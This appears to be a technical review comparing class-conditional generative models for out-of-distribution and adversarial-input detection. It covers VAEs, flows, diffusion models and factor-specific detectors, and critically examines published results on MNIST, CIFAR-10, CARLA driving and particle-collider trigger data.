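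On clean digits, the model was 99.0% accurate. To fool it, an attacker had to change an image by a median distance of 2.3 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network and 1.4 for the best defence of the time. Many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to people too. The advantage depends on how one measures the change. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, the standard version was 8% accurate, but a version that first turned every pixel black or white was 77% accurate.

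Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and tried to turn it into an image the model would classify with at least 90% confidence. This worked on the ordinary network and the earlier defence, but not on their own model. Part of the protection comes from a constant they add to each class's likelihood before computing the probabilities. If an image has a low likelihood under all ten classes, the constant dominates and every class gets about the same probability, so the constant acts like a threshold on the density. Unconditional models also give noise a very low likelihood, so the test is weak evidence about plain unfamiliar images, whose likelihood may be high enough to outweigh the constant.

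A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy. This is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the class decoders differ, but in nearly half the cases a wrong decoder fit the photograph better than the right one. Modelling every class separately also means that each decoder learns from only a tenth of the images.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) use a single conditional VAE for all classes, a design closer to the DVN's. One of their detectors rejects an image if $\log p(x,\hat y)$ is too low for its predicted label, with a separate threshold for each class. They estimate the density with ten codes per label. Unlike in the DVN, the encoder receives the label and the loss does not penalize label information in the code.

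Li and colleagues' models classified more than 98% of MNIST digits correctly, but the two versions they report for the full CIFAR-10 stayed below 50%. They therefore ran their main tests on only the photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, where accuracy exceeded 90%. Even on these images, the detector missed attacks that altered each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that a person can easily see. They suspect that the squared-error loss is the cause, since it adds only about 15 nats for such a change if the decoder variance is 1.

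Detection improved when the VAE modelled the features of a trained classifier instead of the pixels. With these features, accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes was about 90%. The classifier had already discarded much of the variation unrelated to the class, which fits the experiment with digits on photographic backgrounds.

### Whether a label-free code changes the arithmetic

These models' failures do not directly test the DVN, because none of the models forces the decoder to use the label while sharing one code across all classes. The flows of Fetaya et al. and Ardizzone et al. cannot do this, because their codes preserve all the information in the image, including its class.

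The reply is partly right, because a simple decoder can lose far more without the label than the 2.3-nat limit suggests. If the code in the one-number example of cats and trucks holds only the deviation from the class average, an ideal decoder without the label would output two peaks, one for each class, and lose $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian decoder has only one peak, so without the label it would place that peak halfway between the classes and lose 4.5 nats. If 100 pixels differed between the classes in this way, the ideal decoder would still lose 0.69 nats, but the Gaussian one would lose 450. Training therefore strongly rewards a Gaussian decoder for using $y$ once the label is gone from the code.

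For a familiar image with the wrong label, the same crude decoder should produce a large error, so the penalty ought to help with the first task. But the ten VAEs of Schott and colleagues, whose decoders depend on the label by construction, still misclassified nearly half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their search chose the best code separately for each class, whereas the DVN uses the same codes for every label, which leaves less room to fit an image under the wrong label. The simplest check would be to use the DVN as a classifier by choosing the label with the highest score, but Che and colleagues' tables do not include its accuracy.

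For OOD inputs, the only direct evidence is the ablation on house numbers, where the penalty made a large difference. The penalty probably lowered the scores of house numbers under every label, most likely by making the decoder reconstruct them worse, rather than exposing labels that don't fit. If the house numbers still had a high density averaged over labels, each would pass under at least one label. A classifier whose choices were unrelated to the DVN's scores would pick the highest-scoring label about one time in ten, so the DVN would accept at least about 10% of the house numbers. It accepted only 1.6%, which the averaged density could still allow if the classifier systematically picked labels other than the ones the DVN scores highest. Comparing each house number's scores under all ten labels would settle the question.

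### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors of this kind do not reliably catch attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. In Fetaya and colleagues' tests, between 0% and 100% of such attacks succeeded undetected, depending on the attack and the dataset. The 100% rate was on CIFAR-10, and they link it to the blends that their model accepts. Li and colleagues found that an attack on both parts lowered the detection rate but also fooled the classifier less often. They do not claim that their models would withstand every attack.

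Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect model can still fail. In their construction, most inputs of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball, and most inputs of class 1 lie much farther out. Both classes also have a few inputs inside the ball. The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions, the shell contains nearly all of their combined volume, so the model gives class 0 almost no probability inside the ball.

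Suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the ball has radius 1 and the shell is 0.01 thick. Let one class-0 input in a thousand and one class-1 input in a million lie inside the ball. The divergence of the model from the true distribution is then only about 0.01 nats. Inside the ball, the true probability of class 0 is 99.9%, but the model gives class 1 a probability of almost 1. Nearly half of all inputs lie in the shell, and moving any of them inwards by 0.01 changes the model's predicted class.

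Conditioning on the label does not reveal the change. The moved input's log-density under the wrong label is about 16.8 nats higher than the original input's under the right label, and far higher than that of an ordinary class-1 input. The example is artificial, and real photographs may not be arranged this way, but it rules out any general proof that a well-fitted conditional model detects every attack.

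### Class-conditional diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and one that also receives a label can classify images in the same way as the flows. It removes noise from the image under each label and assigns the label that gives the smallest error. Using the same noise for every label cancels much of the variation unrelated to the class. As with the other models, the comparison shows which label fits best, not whether the image resembles the training data.

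According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), reconstruction-based detectors in medical imaging typically use diffusion models conditioned on a fixed label such as "healthy". The detector rebuilds a scan as if the patient were healthy and looks for differences. This changes the task from detecting an unfamiliar input to detecting a familiar input with the wrong label, which conditioning handles better, but it works only if the anomaly is a departure from one known class. The same paper notes that exact diffusion likelihoods share the limitations of other likelihood scores.

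Ding and colleagues also describe a version of their detector that follows the DVN's rule with a different model. A classifier turns the image into a feature vector and predicts a label, and a diffusion model scores the vector under that label. They expect conditioning to give higher likelihoods to typical members of each class. The limit of $\log 10$ applies to feature vectors as well as pixels, but an encoder trained to classify removes much of the texture and background that hide a few nats of evidence about the label, so a wrong label should be easier to detect.

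## Related detectors and current alternatives

The DVN keeps the class out of the latent code and gives it to the decoder separately. Several related autoencoders instead store the class, or another property such as rain, in a known part of the code. As a result, they detect different mistakes, and some can also identify which property is unfamiliar.

### Putting the class into the code

Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, give each class its own region of code space. An ordinary VAE pulls every code towards one Gaussian centred on zero. Theirs pulls the codes of class $y$ towards a Gaussian with its own centre $m_y$, so the KL term becomes

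$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big((\mu_j-m_{y,j})^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The detector rejects an input if its code is far from every centre or the decoder reconstructs the input badly. *Improved Anomaly Detection through Conditional Latent Space VAE Ensembles* (Åström and Sopasakis, 2024) also fits a separate Gaussian to each class, and combines several such VAEs.

Centring each class's latent codes on a different point makes unknown classes easier to detect from the code alone. If cat codes centre on $-3$ and truck codes on $+3$, an unfamiliar input with a code at 0 is far from both. When the code is independent of the label, cat and truck codes both centre on 0, so the same input has a typical code and can be detected only if the model reconstructs it badly.

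If the latent code depends on the class, a detector can also catch a wrong label without running the decoder, by comparing the label with the code. This works only if the label comes from a separate classifier, because a label predicted from the code would always match it.

A decoder that receives the label along with the latent code may ignore the label. Testing an input by changing the decoder's label therefore requires either a latent code that is independent of the label or some other way to make the decoder respond to the label.

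*C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) trains the decoder on wrong labels as well as true ones. It first trains the encoder as part of a classifier and freezes it. The decoder then learns to reproduce an image from its code and true label, and to produce an image of a different class when the same code is paired with that class's label. A cat with the label "truck" should therefore come out as a truck. This works even if the code reveals the class completely, because the training data contain cat codes paired with truck labels. The method needs no estimate of mutual information.

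C2AE is harder to apply to captions than to classes, since a caption written for one bird may fit another quite well. It never trains on unfamiliar images, so its training does not ensure a large error on an image such as a house number. At test time, it decodes the input under every label and keeps the smallest error, so, like the best-label score, it misses wrong labels. To catch them, the user would have to threshold the error under the predicted label instead.

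### Detectors that name the unfamiliar factor

A self-driving car's detector has to identify what makes a camera image unfamiliar, because the right response depends on the cause. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of a driving model trained in dry cities. On a rural road, the car should perhaps return control to the driver. In rain, it may be safer to switch to a more cautious model.

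In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020) train one beta-VAE for each factor on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 street scenes. For time of day, they train on 1,000 daytime images. They then find the coordinate of the code whose KL term differs most between the training images and a validation set that includes night images. The detector rejects an image if that KL term exceeds a threshold set at a percentile of the training values. Each test set has 100 images.

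| Factor | Threshold percentile | False alarms to expect | False alarms reported | Unfamiliar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 75th | 25 | 1 | 95 |
| Traffic | 70th | 30 | 10 | 74 |
| Pedestrians | 92nd | 8 | 0 | 100 |

The third column follows from the second, since a threshold at the 75th percentile rejects a quarter of the training images. The reported false alarm rates are much lower, probably because the familiar test images came from the same scene and so resembled one another. I would expect rates closer to the third column on varied streets.

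The pedestrian detector may be responding to cars, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it responds to pedestrians. It shares its training and test images with the traffic detector, and the unfamiliar images all show heavy traffic together with pedestrians. None of the VAEs could reconstruct the pedestrians. Sundar and colleagues also report that their detectors became unreliable when the background varied a lot, and that increasing the code to 100 coordinates didn't help.

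The KL term is also an odd choice of score because it measures distance from the prior, not from the training codes. Suppose daytime images have codes near $+2$ in some coordinate and night images near $-2$, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coordinate separates day from night, but the KL term is 2.32 nats for both.

### One network for several factors

A car with dozens of factors to monitor can't run a separate VAE for each. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a single beta-VAE and use only its encoder while driving. They choose $\beta$ and the size of the code to maximise the mutual information gap, which is the difference between how much information the best and second-best coordinates contain about a factor. They then select the coordinates that vary most in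 scenes where rain or brightness changes. They use five coordinates for detection, and one each to identify rain and brightness.

The score combines evidence from 20 successive frames. Each frame gets a conformal p-value $p_i$, the share of calibration images with a KL score at least as high. The detector then computes

$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{20}\varepsilon\,p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon,$$

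which grows when small p-values persist. If all 20 p-values are 0.5, $\log M$ is about $-2$. If all are 0.05, it is about 16. A running sum of $\log M$ triggers the alarm when it passes a threshold.

This calculation assumes that the frames are independent, but they are not. The simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second and took 13 images per second, so 20 frames cover only 0.77 metres of road. One unusual but harmless view would therefore produce a run of small p-values. The researchers set the alarm thresholds by trial runs, so the p-values do not guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

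In CARLA, an open driving simulator, the detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.98%. Its sensitivity was at least 96% for both rain and brightness. It took 74 milliseconds per image, just under the 77 milliseconds between frames. Alarms came after an average delay of 12.6 frames, or about a second. The car travels half a metre in that time at the test speed, but would travel 13 metres at 50 kilometres per hour.

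Raising $\beta$ improved detection of one factor more than it improved overall detection. An ordinary VAE with $\beta=1$ and five selected coordinates had an F1 score of 95.83%, about one point lower than with the higher $\beta$, but its sensitivity to the factor it detected worse was 63%. The best mutual information gap was only 0.0018 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, so the code was barely disentangled by that measure.

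The most interesting test used a new road with familiar rain and brightness. The detector raised an alarm while the two factor scores stayed below their thresholds, which correctly implies that something else had changed. Ramakrishna and colleagues put the precision of this judgement at 46%, compared with roughly 1% for the other detectors they tried. (Their formulas for precision and recall are the wrong way round, so the 46% is really a recall. The F1 score is unaffected.)

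In a preliminary test on real street images, the detector flagged 65 of 70 images from an unfamiliar scene and accepted all 30 from a familiar one. Gaps between successive images, coarse labels, and backgrounds full of trees, shadows and reflections all caused difficulties. The method also depends on scenes in which only one factor changes, and these were hard to find.

### Assigning each factor a coordinate before training

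Rahiminasab and colleagues avoid searching for the right coordinate afterwards. They reserve coordinate 3 of the code for rain and coordinate 6 for the city, and train the VAE to respect that choice. The training data consist of four groups of 750 CARLA images, which combine two cities with low or moderate rain. Two rules then apply to any pair of images from groups that differ only in rain:

1. The codes must differ in coordinate 3.
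2. The codes must stay the same in every other coordinate.

The same rules apply to the city and coordinate 6. The KL divergence between the two codes measures their difference, and is 32 nats if the codes have means of $-2$ and $+2$ and a standard deviation of 0.5. The training loss expresses the rules in fuzzy logic, where a rule can be partly true, and averages them with the usual VAE terms.

Partial satisfaction matters because the second rule can't hold exactly. Two images from different groups also differ in passing cars, buildings and other unlabelled details. The remaining 28 coordinates must describe those differences for the decoder to reconstruct the images.

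At test time, the detector fits a mixture of Gaussians to each reserved coordinate and flags values that are improbable under the mixture. The unfamiliar images had no rain, heavy rain or a third city. The AUROC was 98% for rain and 89% for the city. On the same data, the method of Ramakrishna and colleagues reached 70% and 25%. It had selected the same coordinate for both factors, although another coordinate carried more information about the city. The original version of their method also used 20 frames, whereas this test used separate images.

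According to the paper, each test had equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. For the rain test, the group sizes allow this only if 324 images of the third city with ordinary rain count as unfamiliar. A score that depended on rain alone could then reach an AUROC of at most 87.5%. More likely, the test had 1,620 familiar and 972 unfamiliar images, in which case the AUROC would still be valid.

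The results also show that a coordinate can distinguish the familiar values of a factor perfectly and still miss a new one, so mutual information with known values is a poor substitute for a test on unfamiliar ones. With two equally common cities, the mutual information between a coordinate and the city is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Coordinate 6 reached that maximum. A competing method's coordinate did too, but its AUROC for the third city was only about 50%.

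This approach needs groups of images that share the same factor values, but not a label for each image. But the number of groups is the product of the number of values each factor can take. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 groups, and at 750 images per group the training set would need 768,000 images.

### Shrinking the encoder, and what the bounds cover

*Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) compresses this encoder for small onboard computers. It trains a smaller student network to produce the same distribution of codes as the original. It also adds two constraints meant to preserve the roles of the reserved coordinates, and raises the weight of each during training until the student satisfies it within a set margin.

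Removing half the neurons from each layer shrank the model from 12.4 to 4.37 megabytes. On the processor of a Jetson Nano, a small computer board, the time per image fell from 132 to 54 milliseconds. This raised the model's speed from about 8 images per second to 18, and the simulated car above needs 13.

The AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for the background, although the paper describes detection performance as preserved. For rain, the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order rose from 3% to about 14%, which is a large loss in accuracy for the memory saved.

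The guarantees in the title concern the training losses. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a low value limits how far the loss on new images from the training distribution can exceed the loss on the training images. The bounds don't cover images of heavy rain or a new city, and they contain no term for the detector's errors.

They may also be too loose to use. The bound contains the factor $\sqrt{8.7\,d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training images. If $d$ is the number of weights, as is usual in such bounds, it is about 1.1 million for a 4.37-megabyte network with four bytes per weight. With 3,000 images, the factor is about 56, and the formula multiplies it by the size of the input and by the network's sensitivity to changes. The losses fall within a narrow range, so unless the other factors are tiny, the bound is higher than any possible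 loss.

### Conditioning on known causes

The condition in a conditional VAE can be a set of measurements. In *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Pol, Berger and colleagues (2020) monitor the trigger system of CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The trigger reduces 40 million particle collisions per second to the 1,000 the experiment can store. A fast first stage passes events to a slower second stage, so the second-stage rates depend on the first-stage rates. Their model takes four first-stage rates as the condition $k$ and describes the 24 second-stage rates $x$ that depend on them.

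The right quantity here is clearly $p(x|k)$. If the first-stage rate is unusual but the second-stage rates respond normally, the second stage has no fault, yet a model of $p(x,k)$ would still raise an alarm.

The detector uses two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high. To catch a fault in a single rate, one score takes the largest squared error among the rates, each relative to a variance that the decoder learns, because an average would dilute the fault. With 100 measurements, as in the synthetic test, the sum of the squared errors has a standard deviation of about 14. A single error of five standard deviations adds 25, which is less than two standard deviations of the sum. The same error would stand out as the largest, because the chance that any of 100 ordinary measurements is that far off is less than one in ten thousand.

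The other score, the KL term of the code, detects small shifts that affect a group of related rates together. Suppose increasing one coordinate of the code by 1 raises each of the six rates in a group by one standard deviation of its noise. If all six are three standard deviations too high, the best code has a mean of 2.57 in that coordinate, and the KL term rises by 3.3 nats. If six rates in six different groups are off by the same amount, the KL terms rise by only 0.55 nats in total. The operators want this difference because coordinated deviations point to a faulty component, while scattered ones are usually chance.

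Pol and colleagues tested this on 2,800 samples with artificial faults, because the operators' own labels also reflect problems elsewhere in the detector. They report the results as curves and consider them good enough for further tests in production. However, a plain VAE did slightly better than the conditional one when few false alarms were allowed, which is the condition that operators of a system running around the clock would care most about. Pol and colleagues suggest that their choice of trigger rates may be the reason.

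Their experiment on handwritten digits treated as anomalies the test digits on which a standard classifier had a high loss, such as a 4 that looks like a 9. The KL term of a plain VAE did not help find these digits, but it became useful once the encoder and decoder also received the label. Their explanation is that the class dominates the code of a plain VAE, whereas a code that does not have to represent the class can describe the handwriting. The DVN's penalty is also meant to keep the class out of the code.

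### Conditioning on the previous state

Prashant and colleagues' detector for software agents uses five conditional VAEs, each conditioned on the current state. The table shows its AUROC, in per cent, on four simulated control tasks, alongside the best result from four earlier detectors in each column.

| Task | Rarely visited states | Changed physics | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 85.2 (85.0) | 71.4 (63.2) | 80.9 (73.3) |
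| Ant | 93.6 (87.7) | 86.0 (85.3) | 76.8 (82.9) |
| Pendulum | 79.7 (82.3) | 69.6 (70.0) | 77.0 (81.4) |
| CartPole | 77.1 (75.5) | 73.7 (75.0) | 75.7 (77.9) |

The conditional VAEs perform best in six of the twelve comparisons. Their advantage is that they were designed for all three columns, unlike any earlier detector in the comparison. Some of the errors are unavoidable because the altered physics came from ranges that include the training values, so a few "changed" environments were almost identical to the original.

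Each VAE's encoder receives the next state, which the decoder has to reconstruct. In CartPole, a state is only four numbers, so a latent code of similar size could copy it. The decoder could then ignore the current state, which is the same fault as ignoring the label, and the method includes no penalty against this.

The detector's threshold is the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors from ordinary transitions. It flags a transition if all five errors reach the threshold. The guaranteed detection in the paper's title refers to a claimed detection rate of at least $1-\delta$.

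With $\delta=0.05$, the threshold lies below 95% of ordinary errors, so the detector flags between 75% and 95% of ordinary transitions, depending on how much the five models agree. Calibration on ordinary data can't establish anything about unfamiliar transitions unless we also assume that their errors tend to be at least as large as ordinary ones. Even then, requiring all five models to agree lowers the guaranteed detection rate from 95% to 75%.

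A detector that ignored its input and flagged 95% of all transitions at random would also satisfy the claim. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use the ensemble to reduce them. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the AUROC figures. Conformal calibration can provide a useful guarantee when applied in the usual direction, to limit false alarms, as for the DVN.

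### Detectors that use an existing classifier

The main alternatives to all these designs compute a score from the features or logits of an existing classifier, without training a generative model of the input. Logits are the raw outputs that the classifier converts into probabilities. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, which Che and colleagues used for comparison, work this way.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they discard the logits' overall level, which can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar truck a logit of 12 for "truck" and 2 for every other class, and gives an invoice 5 for "truck" and $-5$ for every other class. Both inputs get a 99.96% probability of "truck". But the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits (often called the energy score, up to sign) is 12.0 for the truck and 5.0 for the invoice.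 Computing it takes almost no time, whereas a DVN runs its decoder 100 times.

These scores use only the information that remains in the classifier's features. If an attacker alters an image of a cat so that its features match those of a truck, every score based on those features will be normal. A DVN also uses the pixels, which may explain why it did better than the Mahalanobis method against the attacks in Che and colleagues' tests.

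A pretrained vision-language model, such as CLIP, can serve as a detector without training on the user's images. It maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space, so the detector can compare an image with the name of each class. Suppose a truck photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "truck" and 0.20 to each of nine other names. If the model multiplies similarities by 100 before computing probabilities, "truck" gets a probability of 99.96%. If an invoice has a similarity of 0.21 to one name and 0.20 to each of the others, its highest probability is 23%, and the detector rejects it.

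The detector treats an image as unfamiliar when it matches none of the listed names, regardless of whether the classifier has trained on such images. A truck in heavy rain still matches the word "truck", so the detector accepts it even if the classifier has only trained on dry roads. Detectors for driving are meant to catch this case.

Among current methods, diffusion models are the most similar to the DVN because they also estimate how probable an input is. The version by Ding and colleagues scores the features of a pretrained encoder instead of pixels, so it misses differences that the encoder doesn't capture, just as logit scores miss differences that the classifier doesn't capture. It also needs additional compute to train and run the diffusion model.

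Comparing these families fairly requires testing them with the same classifier and images. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, was built for this and reports results on near and far OOD data separately. In version 1.5, from 2023, no detector performed best on every dataset. That ranking is too old to use for choosing a detector, but the near-OOD results are still the ones to look at first. Che and colleagues' experiments predate the benchmark, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in its tables.

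### Choosing a detector

If the classifier is fixed, its features are accessible and the only aim is to reject unfamiliar subjects, a score based on features or logits is the sensible place to start. The DVN's small lead over a well-tuned Mahalanobis method hardly justifies training four extra networks. If the classifier is accessible only through an interface that returns just a label, feature scores cannot be computed, but a DVN still works as long as labelled images of the same classes are available.

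Detecting wrong labels is the best reason to use a class-conditional model. When there are few classes, training on mismatched labels, as C2AE does, is simpler than using a mutual-information penalty. The DVN's penalty is the more natural choice for captions, although the DVN's results on captions were weak. If class names are available but labelled images are not, a vision-language model is the obvious option.

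A conditional VAE is much easier to justify for a few dozen measurements with known causes than for photographs. The measurements contain less irrelevant detail that could dominate the score, and engineers often know in advance which ones should vary together. Given the result on the trigger data, they should still run a plain VAE alongside the conditional one.

If the system has to respond differently to rain and to an unknown road, it needs one of the factor detectors. The version with reserved coordinates has the best results, but they come from a simulator with two factors. Before relying on it, I would collect real images in which only one factor changes and check that the rain score stays low on a new road in ordinary weather.
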